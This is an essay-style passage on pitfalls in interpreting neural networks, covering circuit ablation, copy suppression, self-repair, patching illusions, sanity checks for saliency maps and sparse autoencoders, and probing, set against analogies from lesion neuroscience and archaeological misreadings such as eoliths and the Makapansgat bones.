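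The evidence for these labels varies. Wang and colleagues checked whether the name movers copy names partly by using the weights. When they simulated a name mover attending to a single name, that name was among its five highest-scoring outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. "S-inhibition" describes an effect on other heads during this task. When they patched the S-inhibition heads, the name movers attended more to "John".

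The induction heads play a different role in the circuit from the one they are known for. Their output mainly carries the position of the first "John" to the S-inhibition heads, and Wang and colleagues didn't work out how it does this. So even a well-understood kind of head can have a causal role that its name doesn't suggest.

If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, as the account also suggests, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this prediction by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. This is good evidence that detecting repetition matters, although, as they acknowledge, someone could have thought of such inputs without knowing the circuit.

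### Testing the circuit as a whole

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Wang and colleagues tested it in three ways.

*Faithfulness* measures how closely the circuit matches the whole model's performance. Setting every head outside the circuit to its average lowered the logit difference by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But a simpler circuit that left out several kinds of head came within 0.1 of the whole model. A good faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

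A circuit is *complete* if it and the model still perform alike after losing the same heads. If the model has two mechanisms for a task and the circuit contains only one, removing that one will disable the circuit but not the model. The full circuit did well when the researchers removed heads at random or one class at a time, and the simpler circuit did worse. Both circuits failed badly when the researchers searched for the most damaging sets of heads to remove. For some sets, the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

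*Minimality* means that every head in the circuit contributes. Each head contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference once the researchers had removed suitable other heads.

The circuit consists only of attention heads, and the feed-forward layers show why that is a limitation. Removing any one of them, apart from the first, left the model able to do the task. Removing all the layers after the first made the task impossible. A researcher who tested only one layer at a time would have concluded that almost none of them mattered. (Chen and colleagues' later discovery of other circuits for the same task makes it even harder to call this one *the* circuit.)

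### Two heads that lowered the right answer

Two heads, 10.7 (head 7 in layer 10) and 11.10, seemed to work against the rest. They attended to names and then lowered those names' scores, which made "Mary" less likely. Wang and colleagues called them *negative name mover heads* and speculated that they might help the model "hedge", since a confident wrong prediction incurs a large loss.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text and found a more general operation. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. In the sentences about John and Mary, the word the model is about to copy happens to be the right answer, so the same operation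 looks harmful.

The new interpretation depended on evidence that the original task couldn't provide. McDougall and colleagues looked at the 5% of predictions where the head had the largest effect. These predictions accounted for half of the head's benefit to the model. Of the cases they sampled, 80% met their criteria for copy suppression.

They also examined the weights. For about 85% of the tokens (words and word pieces) in the model's vocabulary, attending to a token put that token's own score among the ten that fell most. The weights that control attention showed a matching pattern. For about 96% of tokens, when the model was predicting a token, the head attended most strongly to an earlier occurrence of it. These matches were much weaker when the current token was used in place of the predicted one. That counts against the possibility that the head was simply matching similar vectors,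 which could happen because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them as outputs.

McDougall and colleagues' most useful intervention removed everything the head does except copy suppression, which preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions. Removing the whole head shows only that it matters, whereas this test can show that a proposed operation is wrong, because a wrong description would preserve little of the effect. Almost a quarter of the effect remains unexplained, and they don't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

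They also did not infer why the head exists. Removing its direct effect changed the model from overconfident to underconfident overall. That fits the idea of hedging, but it could be a by-product. Training may instead have formed the head to correct crude copying by earlier heads, or to counteract a tendency to repeat the current token that comes from using the same matrix for input and output. They suggested looking at training checkpoints to see whether negative heads appear at the same time as heads that copy. There is good evidence for what operation the head performs and how it affects predictions, but which function it was selected for is still an open question.

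### When other parts compensate

Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, even though these heads were supposed to produce the answer. Wang and colleagues found eight other heads that contributed directly to the right answer once the name movers were removed, and called them *backup name mover heads*. They suggested that these backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

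When the name movers are removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the negative heads suppress it less, even though they perform the same operation as before. McDougall and colleagues calculated that this accounts for 39% of the compensation. The word "backup" is misleading for this part of the compensation because it suggests that the model has spare heads in case of damage. McDougall and colleagues also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models trained without dropout, so this sort of compensation probably doesn't need dropout.

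The backup heads, by contrast, normally attend less to a name when the name movers are copying it, so they attend to it more when the name movers are removed. McDougall and colleagues could only partly explain how the name movers control this attention.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, showed that such compensation, called *self-repair*, isn't limited to one task or to GPT-2. They removed individual attention heads from models of several families and sizes and tested the models on text from the whole training distribution. Later parts of the model made up for some of the loss, but the amount varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes these parts overcorrected.

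One cause of self-repair is the normalisation step that rescales the final vector to a standard size before a transformer computes its output scores. If removing a head makes the vector smaller, the rescaling enlarges everything that remains. This can restore part of the lost score, even though the normalisation step isn't there to compensate for missing heads. Rushing and Nanda also found small sets of neurons that contribute to self-repair. More speculatively, they suggest that each layer refines a running prediction of the next token. If so, later layers would correct many errors in that prediction, including those introduced by an ablation.

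If ablating an attention head has little effect, the head may have contributed little, or it may have contributed a lot and later parts of the network may have compensated for its removal. Researchers can distinguish these cases by removing the head twice, once with the later parts held at their original values and once with those parts free to respond. The first result measures the head's direct contribution, and the difference between the two measures the compensation.

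### Opening a path that the network doesn't use

Self-repair can hide a part that matters, while patching can lead researchers to pick out something that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can happen when researchers patch a single direction in a layer's activations instead of the whole layer.

Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units whose output always equals its input. For an input of 1, the units hold (1, 0, 1). The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit carries the input but has no effect on the output. The second unit could affect the output, but it is always zero, so the input reaches the output only through the third.

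Now suppose a researcher patches in activity from a run where the input was 5, so that the units held (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. But consider the direction halfway between the first two units, $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. Patching along it gives

$$h + \big(v\cdot(h'-h)\big)\,v = (1,0,1) + (2,2,0) = (3,2,1),$$

where $h$ holds the original activations and $h'$ the new ones. The output is $2\times 2 + 1 = 5$ again. The two runs differ along this direction only because of the unused first unit, but the patch transfers half of that difference to the second unit, which is normally dormant. Judging by the output alone, the researcher would conclude that the network stores its input along $v$.

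Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction that records which name comes first in a feed-forward layer that Wang and colleagues had found to contribute little. They measured the fall in the logit difference as a percentage of its original value, so a fall of more than 100% means the wrong name is now ahead on average.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference |
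|---|---|
| The whole feed-forward layer | −8% |
| One learned direction in that layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that can't affect the layer's output | 13.5% |
| One learned direction in the main vector at the end of the sentence | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next step can't read | 127.5% |

Patching the whole layer slightly helped the model, but patching one direction within it did a lot of harm. Removing the part of that direction that has no effect by itself eliminated most of the harm. Patching the direction in the main vector that carries information from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers kept most of its effect after the same removal.

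Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to the word "illusion" because they regard such directions as reflecting how networks really spread information across many neurons. They also argued that the test rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, they removed the inert part of the third unit's direction and found that patching the rest gave an output of only 1.8.

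That calculation depends on the length of the remaining direction. Wu and colleagues left it shorter than before, whereas Makelov and colleagues defined patching for directions of standard length. With the length restored, the output is 5, so the third unit passes the test. The misleading direction also passes, because only one direction in this network can affect the output, and removing the part of either direction that has no effect leaves that one. The toy example therefore illustrates the problem well but can't show whether the test detects it.

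Wu and colleagues had a stronger point about GPT-2, where patching the suspect direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases. They considered this a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial effect can still matter because several parts often contribute to one signal and three effects of that size would change the answer.

The main question is how to explain the result for the whole layer. The layer may not normally carry the order of the names to the output, or it may carry the order twice, in two signals that cancel out, with the patch changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues thought the second explanation implausible, because their results suggest that such directions exist in nearly every feed-forward layer that lies between two communicating parts. Their reasoning seems right. The direction shows how GPT-2 *could*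 track the names, much as the replica batons showed what someone could do with a baton.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) recommends the same comparison with patching the whole state, and points out that even the direction Makelov and colleagues endorsed had a larger effect than the whole vector it belongs to (140.7% against 123.6%). A direction found by searching for a large effect can exaggerate the effect even when it is in the right place. Checking that the patched activations are of normal size isn't enough to catch this, because a patch along one direction never moves them further than replacing the whole state would.

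### Lesions in brains

Neuroscientists have inferred functions from brain damage for more than a century. Many put most trust in the *double dissociation*, in which damage to region A impairs one task but not another, and damage to region B does the reverse. This pattern seems to show that each region is for the task that its loss impairs.

Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000), in *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, tested the usual ways of inferring a region's function from the effects of damage. They damaged parts of a simulation of the connections between the thalamus and the cortex, recorded where activity fell, and applied each inference. All of them, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. Damage to one part of a connected system also reduces activity elsewhere, so a task may fail because activity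 has fallen in a region that is still intact.

A second lesion can reverse the effect of the first. James Sprague reported in 1966 that cats with damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain stopped responding to things on the opposite side of their visual field. They began responding again after he damaged part of the midbrain on the side opposite the first lesion. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell built models that reproduced paradoxical effects of this kind. Removing the negative heads from GPT-2 has a somewhat similar effect, since the model then gets better at choosing the name.

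Young and colleagues could reliably work out which structures contributed to what in a simple network when they combined lesion results with knowledge of the connections and a precise definition of function. Interpretability researchers are well placed to do the same because they already know every connection in the networks they study.

The timing of damage also matters, because suddenly silencing a brain region can disrupt a behavior that the brain can produce without it. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied Nif, a small region of the zebra finch brain. When they silenced Nif with a drug, the birds' songs soon degenerated into something like a young bird's babbling. But birds whose Nif they had permanently destroyed sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later.

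Recordings suggested why. Nif sends excitatory signals to HVC, the region that controls the song's timing. When the researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain, activity in HVC dropped sharply, and some of the first songs afterwards were badly degraded. HVC's background activity recovered within hours, and the song had reliably recovered by the second day. HVC had apparently needed Nif's input to stay active, but did not need information from it to produce the song. Otchy and colleagues call this role *permissive* rather than *instructive*.

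They found the same discrepancy in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing the motor cortex disrupted the skill, but rats with permanent damage there could still perform it. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the discovery began when one of the researchers accidentally damaged a rat's motor cortex while injecting the drug. The researchers then destroyed the area completely, and ten days later the rat pressed the lever correctly without having practised since.

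The lack of practice matters because recovery can also mean that another region has taken over. *Methods matter* describes two brain structures that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanent damage to either one causes only temporary problems, while damage to both causes lasting ones. Someone who studied only permanent damage to one structure might wrongly conclude that it plays no role in eye movements.

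A trained network can't recover over several days as HVC did, because its weights stay fixed, so every ablation is more like the drug than the permanent lesion. But interpretability researchers can still separate permissive from instructive roles by comparing two kinds of ablation. Setting a head's output to zero removes both its information and its usual level of activity. Setting it to its average removes only the varying information, as if Nif had gone on exciting HVC without passing on any information about the song. If zeroing a head ruins performance and averaging doesn't, later parts of the network probably rely on its steady output.

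### A "Donkey Kong transistor"

Lesions can mislead even in a machine that people understand completely. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I. They had the full wiring diagram of its 3,510 transistors and treated the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as its behaviours.

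In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time from a simulated MOS 6502 chip and checked whether each of three video games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game when removed. By the usual logic of lesion studies, a transistor needed only for Donkey Kong might be considered a "Donkey Kong transistor".

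Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, and one game happens to need a transistor that the others don't. A fourth game might need it too. The lesion results were correct, but grouping the transistors by game doesn't reflect how the chip is designed.

"Negative name mover" was the same sort of label, because it described the head by its effect on one task. Testing more tasks helps, but McDougall and colleagues also had to find an operation that explained the head's effects across them. Jonas and Kording suggest repeatedly running a single mathematical operation on the chip, so that a lesion affects something simpler than a game. Researchers can approximate this in a language model with very simple inputs, such as repeated random tokens, though even those involve many parts of the model at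 once.

### From relevance to role, and from role to organisation

Hu and colleagues propose principles for avoiding these mistakes, drawing on self-repair and the finches. They begin with measurement, because a result may depend on how researchers intervened. For example, zeroing a head and averaging it can produce different results. They also advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis, since a direction or a group of heads may perform the function rather than a single head. They draw three further distinctions about what a result can establish.

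A network may represent information without using it. In the feed-forward layer that Makelov and colleagues studied, the activation along the inert part of their direction varies with the order of the names, but it can't affect anything later in the network. To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to change that information and find the expected change later in the network.

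Removing a component can show that it affects the output without showing what it does. Removing head 10.7 established its causal relevance, but its causal role became clear only after McDougall and colleagues proposed what operation it performs and tested that proposal.

We can know the role of each part without knowing how the parts depend on one another, which Hu and colleagues call *organisation*. In their example, a motor region in each half of a mouse's brain shows preparatory activity before a planned movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced both sides, it didn't. Evidently, either side can maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one side could not have shown this, just as removing only the name movers could not have shown how much the model can do without the backup heads.

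Finally, Hu and colleagues recommend looking for what stays the same across tasks, training runs and models, then reconsidering the choice of unit. They cite work in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant while the heads that carried it out changed.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the kind of causal evidence they need, using a three-level scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Take a model that refuses harmful requests:

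- An *association* is that some activity predicts refusal.
- An *intervention* result is that changing this activity changes how often the model refuses, on the prompts tested.
- A *counterfactual* is that on one particular prompt, where the model complied, it would have refused if the activity had been different.

Evidence at one level doesn't justify claims at the next. Joshi and colleagues argue that patching shows that a set of parts is *sufficient* to shift the output on average, but not that those parts are necessary or are the only ones that could do it. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that about half used words, such as "encodes" and "the circuit", that readers could take to mean more than the methods had established. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

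They also say that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without more controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for claims about a network's own parts, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with one part changed. But they have to specify what they hold fixed, as Joshi and colleagues point out. Removing the name movers reduces the lead of "Mary" by 5% if later heads can respond, and by much more if they can't. The pessimism is more justified for claims about concepts, such as what the model would have done if it had considered the request less harmful, because nobody knows exactly which activity to change.

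The two schemes complement each other because stronger causal evidence doesn't automatically reveal a part's role. A researcher can know the counterfactual that removing head 10.7 would have raised the score of "Mary" in one particular sentence without knowing that the head suppresses copying.

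## Which misreadings recur in archaeology and in interpretability?

McDougall and colleagues discovered copy suppression by testing a plausible account of an attention head on text they had not used to form it. Archaeologists have abandoned plausible accounts after similar tests, sometimes decades after accepting them. Several of their mistakes have counterparts in interpretability, though none is an exact match.

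### Eoliths

In the late nineteenth century Benjamin Harrison, a grocer in Kent, collected flints with roughly chipped edges from gravels much older than any accepted stone tools. Supporters called them *eoliths* ("dawn stones") and argued that very early people had trimmed them for scraping and cutting. Other collectors soon reported eoliths from Belgium and East Anglia.

The chipped edges of eoliths were good evidence of toolmaking only if flints rarely get such edges in other ways, and nobody had established how often nature chips flint. In 1905 the French palaeontologist Marcellin Boule described very similar pieces from a cement works near Mantes, where machines churned flinty chalk in water. Cart wheels produced them too, so eoliths could form without toolmakers. It was harder to settle whether the ones in the gravel had formed that way, because no experiment could reproduce thousands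 of years of pressure and movement underground.

In *The Differences Between Natural and Human Flaking on Prehistoric Flint Implements* (1939), A. S. Barnes proposed distinguishing the two kinds of flaking by the angle between the surface that took the blow and the scar that the flake left. A toolmaker usually has to strike near an edge with an acute angle to detach a useful flake, while shifting gravel chips edges at any angle. Barnes concluded that no more than a quarter of the angles in a collection of human work should be 90° or more, and the eoliths exceeded that limit.

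The rule applies only to whole collections, because a river will sometimes knock off a flake at an acute angle. It also assumes a particular way of working. People who smash a stone against an anvil get angles closer to 90°, so their genuine tools could fail it.

Users of saliency maps made a similar mistake. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the classifier has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back until no learned weights remained, and compared the maps before and after.

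Randomizing the weights changed some maps, as it should, including the plain gradient map, which shows how much a small change in each pixel would affect the score. But maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, looked almost the same even when every weight was random. They also resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a network. It was therefore a mistake to read a neatly outlined bird as evidence that the network was using the bird, because the outline appeared even when the network had learned nothing about birds.

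Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the result depended on the images. If an image contains a single digit on a black background, a correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, and a random network's map may do the same. The two maps can then match even if the method is sound. They therefore put two objects in each image, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a chosen group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso in the trained network but both objects in the random one.

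Their objection is sound, and it applies to baselines generally. Comparing a trained network with a random one is informative only where a correct explanation of the trained network would look different from one of the random network. But the objection doesn't justify the original use of these maps, because on ordinary pictures of one object, a user still can't tell from a guided-backpropagation map whether the network has learned anything.

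### Interpretable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders have had a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of each feature from the texts that activated it most. The same model was then given passages with certain words marked, and used the description to judge whether those words were the ones that activated the feature.

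In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and its random copies overlapped. Heap and colleagues also ran a control in which a word got a new random vector every time it occurred, and its scores were close to chance. So the score measures whether a feature follows a recognisable pattern in the text. A random network preserves many such patterns because each word enters it as the same vector every time.

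In the smallest models, the random copies scored noticeably lower, which agrees with earlier work on one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different words, and this too separated the trained networks from the random ones. In trained networks the spread grew in later layers, and some features responded to many words that still fitted one description. Features in the random networks mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. This measurement works much like Barnes's angles. People can describe features from both kinds of network, but only training seems to produce describable features that cover many different words.

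In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. In their main comparison, the partly random autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones on every standard test: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for picking out a given concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact about a city without affecting others.

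The autoencoders were a little less random than these figures suggest. The closest baseline let each direction turn up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. When the directions were fixed, the share of variance that one autoencoder reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and editing scores fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Even then, the autoencoders picked out concepts almost as well. Korznikov and colleagues explain that a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will contain some that match a given concept by chance.

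They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, so that they could check which features an autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic of two versions, four autoencoder designs each reproduced about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce activations fairly well using the wrong features.

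*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found active spots in its brain. The researchers had deliberately run many tests without correcting for their number, and some came out positive by chance.

Correcting for the number of tests would have been enough for the salmon, but not for many results about networks, because a random network can beat chance for ordinary reasons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the whole analysis again on many randomised copies. Let $T$ be the score on the trained network and $T_1,\dots,T_B$ the scores on $B$ random copies. The estimated probability of doing this well without training is

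$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies with } T_b \ge T}{B+1}.$$

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

One test case was sentiment in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The test used *probes*, small classifiers trained to predict some property from a network's activations. On 1,000 film-review sentences, probes on every layer predicted whether the review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. A random network still gives "dreadful" the same vector each time, so a probe can learn that the vector goes with bad reviews. BERT may still represent sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies tended to grow in later layers.

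Another case concerned a claim that language models contain a map of the world. In a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, a probe on the word vectors entering the first layer explained about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude. After those vectors had passed through randomised layers, a probe still explained about 38%. A probe at the end of the trained network explained clearly more than that, but only a little more than the probe on the original word vectors. The randomised copies kept the trained word vectors, so the comparison shows only what the layers contributed. Measuring how much of the map came from training would require randomising the word vectors too.

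This misreading resembles the one about eoliths in that both lack a comparison with traces that nothing made for a purpose. The cases differ in two ways. Barnes had to rely on whatever natural breakage he could find, whereas anyone with a network's architecture can make as many random copies as they like. And an eolith was not a tool at all, while a feature in a random network does respond to its word, so the claim about its operation is true. But the feature has no selected function, because no training took place that could have selected it.

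### Flakes from cracked nuts

Long-tailed macaques in southern Thailand crack oil-palm nuts by placing them on one stone and hitting them with another. When a monkey misses the nut, the stones collide and a flake may break off. The monkeys have no use for the flakes and leave them where they fall. Tomos Proffitt and colleagues collected more than a thousand stone pieces from 40 nut-cracking sites and reported in *Wild Macaques Challenge the Origin of Intentional Tool Production* (2023) that many of the flakes fall within the range of those from early hominin sites.

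Comparing these flakes with natural breakage, as Barnes did, would not expose the mistake, since the monkeys struck the stones deliberately to open nuts. Researchers know this because they watched the monkeys. If they had found only the stones, they would probably have concluded that somebody had made the flakes on purpose.

The earliest hominin flakes may still have been made deliberately. Some early sites also have animal bones with cut marks, or blocks of stone from which someone struck a long series of flakes, and missed blows at a nut would not explain either. But a few simple flakes alone are now much weaker evidence of toolmaking. The two accounts might both be true, if hominins first picked up sharp flakes that came off during pounding and later began to make them deliberately.

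Probes can lead to the same error. If a probe can recover the tense of a sentence's verb from a network's activations, that doesn't show that the network learned to represent tense because it needs it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2021), Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, but arranged the training data so that properties such as tense couldn't help with the answer. Probes could often still recover those properties.

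Much of this information came from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. "Walked" and "walks" already have different vectors, and the task did not require the network to erase the difference. In artificial tasks, the networks encoded a property well above chance even when it varied only as noise in the training data. Information may be abundant in a network yet have little to do with its main task, like the carving waste at Binford's hunting stand.

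The random copies of BERT support the same conclusion. Probes for part of speech, such as noun or verb, beat guessing at every layer, but they did significantly better than probes on the random copies only in the middle layers. The other layers also have this information, and most of it was already available from the words themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that those layers lack it.

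A network may therefore use or ignore information that can be decoded from it. To distinguish these cases, Yanai Elazar and colleagues altered BERT's activations in *Amnesic Probing* (2021) so that a simple probe could no longer recover a chosen property, then measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. Since any alteration might do some damage, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. How well a probe could recover a property was a poor guide to how much BERT depended on it. The same is true of people, according to work that Hu and colleagues cite. An object's category can be decoded from activity across much of the human visual system, but activity in only some of those areas predicts how people classify the object.

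A macaque flake and an unused trace of tense are both by-products of a process aimed at something else. But the monkey's blow creates the flake, whereas the network often just fails to remove information that was in its input. The trace may therefore be more like a patch of the stone's original outer surface that survives on a finished tool. Whether a trace is unused also depends on the task. Tense was irrelevant to the task Ravichander and colleagues trained on, but predicting the next word constantly requires it. If developers further train a next-word predictor to sort customer complaints, the model may still encode tense but no longer use it, and the probe's accuracy would not reveal the change.

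### What survived at Makapansgat

Makapansgat is a cave in South Africa with thousands of broken animal bones and a few remains of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans. Raymond Dart, who had named the genus in the 1920s, noticed that some parts of the skeleton were far more common than others. For the antelope humerus, the upper bone of the front leg, he found about ten times as many lower ends as upper ends. He concluded that australopithecines had chosen the parts they could use, with lower humerus ends serving as clubs, and he matched these clubs to dents in fossil baboon skulls. In 1957 he described an industry of bone, tooth and horn tools, which he called the *osteodontokeratic* culture.

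Every humerus has one upper and one lower end, so something must have happened to the bones to produce a ratio of ten to one. Dart assumed the cause was choice. In the 1960s C. K. Brain studied goat bones in villages along the Kuiseb River in Namibia, where people ate the goats and dogs chewed what was left. He found dozens of lower ends and no upper ones, although nobody there was choosing bones for clubs. The upper end is softer and fuses to the shaft later, so chewing destroys it first.

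Brain later showed that the same process could explain deposits like the one at Makapansgat, and that australopithecines were sometimes among the prey. A young australopithecine's skull from Swartkrans, another South African cave, has two holes whose spacing matches that of a leopard's lower canines.

Dart had treated the surviving bones as a fair sample of what the cave's occupants brought in and kept. They were a sample of what chewing and decay had spared. (He was not wrong about everything. Lucinda Backwell and Francesco d'Errico later showed by experiment that wear on some bones from Swartkrans matches the wear from digging into termite mounds. But their evidence was the wear, and they didn't infer tools from which bones were missing.)

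Interpretability researchers also work from filtered evidence, since they often infer what a neuron does from the few texts that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to neurons in BERT's final layer, using BERT's vector for each whole sentence. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to those asking what a song means. Among Wikipedia passages, its top sentences described events and began with a date. In novels, they were about characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

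Each of these patterns would have been convincing alone. To find out how common the problem was, annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them:

| What the ten sentences were | Both annotators saw a pattern | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron's top sentences | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 82% | 18% |
| Sentences chosen at random | 14% | 38% |

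Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four sources of text. Random directions, which combine all the neurons in arbitrary proportions, produced patterns about as often as neurons did, so finding a pattern in a neuron was no reason to think the neuron was a special unit.

Annotators rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences, so their imagination can't be the main explanation. Bolukbasi and colleagues think the way BERT arranges sentences matters more. It places similar sentences near each other, and each source of text occupies its own region. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours, and they resemble one another for that reason. In the same way, the ten northernmost houses in a town are probably close together and may all be bungalows, but that doesn't mean houses become more like bungalows as one goes north. In another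 town, the ten northernmost might be farm cottages.

Some directions did have a more general meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences by how strongly they activated a neuron and checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common. In any single source, 23% to 30% of the combinations of neuron and word showed such a trend, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. The trend appeared in all four sources for 1.9% of combinations, also far more than expected by chance. They recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

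*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because it uses text from many sources and studies neurons that promote one particular next word, whose behaviour should vary less with context. Both precautions help, but the paper acknowledges that varied text can still fail if a neuron reaches its maximum on only one kind of text, because the top examples will then all be of that kind. Examining weaker activations too, as Cammarata and colleagues did for a curve detector, is a useful further check.

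Dart and the readers of neuron 221 both mistook an effect of the filter for a fact about what had passed through it. The comparison is weaker in other respects. The missing bone ends can't be recovered, but a researcher can run a neuron on another dataset in an afternoon. Brain also had a better explanation, while Bolukbasi and colleagues showed only that no single reading of neuron 221 was adequate. Dart was probably wrong that the antelope bones were clubs, but neuron 221 did respond to questions about songs, and that response may be part of what it does.

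### Scrapers, points and trainers

Archaeologists named many stone tools after the use their appearance suggested. Iovita, in *A return to function as the basis of lithic classification*, traces this habit back to the nineteenth century and describes current typologies as a mixture of guessed functions, methods of manufacture and shapes. If you ask an archaeologist whether people skinned a lot of animals at a site with a thousand endscrapers, the answer will probably be no, because an "endscraper" is just a blade with a rounded, trimmed end. Iovita thinks such names survive in large part because archaeologists can switch between the everyday meaning and the technical one.

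In the late 1960s, the Soviet archaeologist Sergei Semenov, who founded the microscopic study of wear on tools, argued with François Bordes about how to tell what a tool was for. Bordes's list of Mousterian types grouped tools by shape and gave many of them functional names, while Semenov wanted to infer function from traces of use. Bordes's approach could be applied to more tools, since every tool has a shape and many have no readable wear. But the evidence has mostly gone against taking the names literally. Examples include Beyries and Anderson-Gerfaud's work on Mousterian tools and Stanley Ahler's 1971 study of "projectile points" from Rodgers Shelter in Missouri, which found that people had used many of them as knives.

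A technical definition doesn't always keep the guess out of the data either. In the 1970s Joachim Hahn and Georges Laplace classified the same collection from Krems-Hundssteig in Austria. They largely agreed when they described tools within a class, but put 206 tools, about 6% of the collection, in different classes. According to Iovita, they seem to have disagreed mainly about what counts as an endscraper.

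Iovita connects the habit to psychology. From about the age of six, children tend to think that an object is for whatever its maker intended, even if someone now uses it differently. Younger children are more willing to call a teapot a watering can if someone waters plants with it. The preference for the maker's intention also appears outside industrial societies. Shuar people in Ecuador, asked about a fishing net hung up as a hammock, preferred to call it a fishing net. This is a reasonable way to think about teapots and nets, but it encourages archaeologists to look for one intended use, and when they can't think of one they may turn to symbolism, as they did with the perforated batons. It is even less suitable for neurons, because nobody designed them for anything.

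Researchers usually have a language model name each feature from the texts that activate it most strongly. In Korznikov and colleagues' procedure, GPT-4o mini read up to 15 texts that strongly activated a feature and wrote a short description of the feature. A second copy then tried to predict from the description which of 100 other texts activated the feature. Half of them did, at various strengths.

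Heap and colleagues published examples from their random networks, and some of the feature descriptions go well beyond the text that activated the features. In a model before any training, one feature was active on the word "trainers". Its top examples concerned staff at a tennis club, equipment for practising medical procedures, and a pair of running shoes. Its description covered nouns for people who train others, but also units of measurement. Another feature, in a model with entirely random weights, responded to "Stark" in the name of a university town in Mississippi, a lighting company and the superhero Tony Stark. Its description referred to people or bodies with authority over something.

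A better description would have just given the word. The language model had searched for a meaning that the examples shared, much as an archaeologist searches for a use for a pointed flint. Testing descriptions on new texts will catch many bad ones, but even a perfect score shows only that a description predicts when a feature is active. Finding out what the rest of the network does with that activity requires an intervention.

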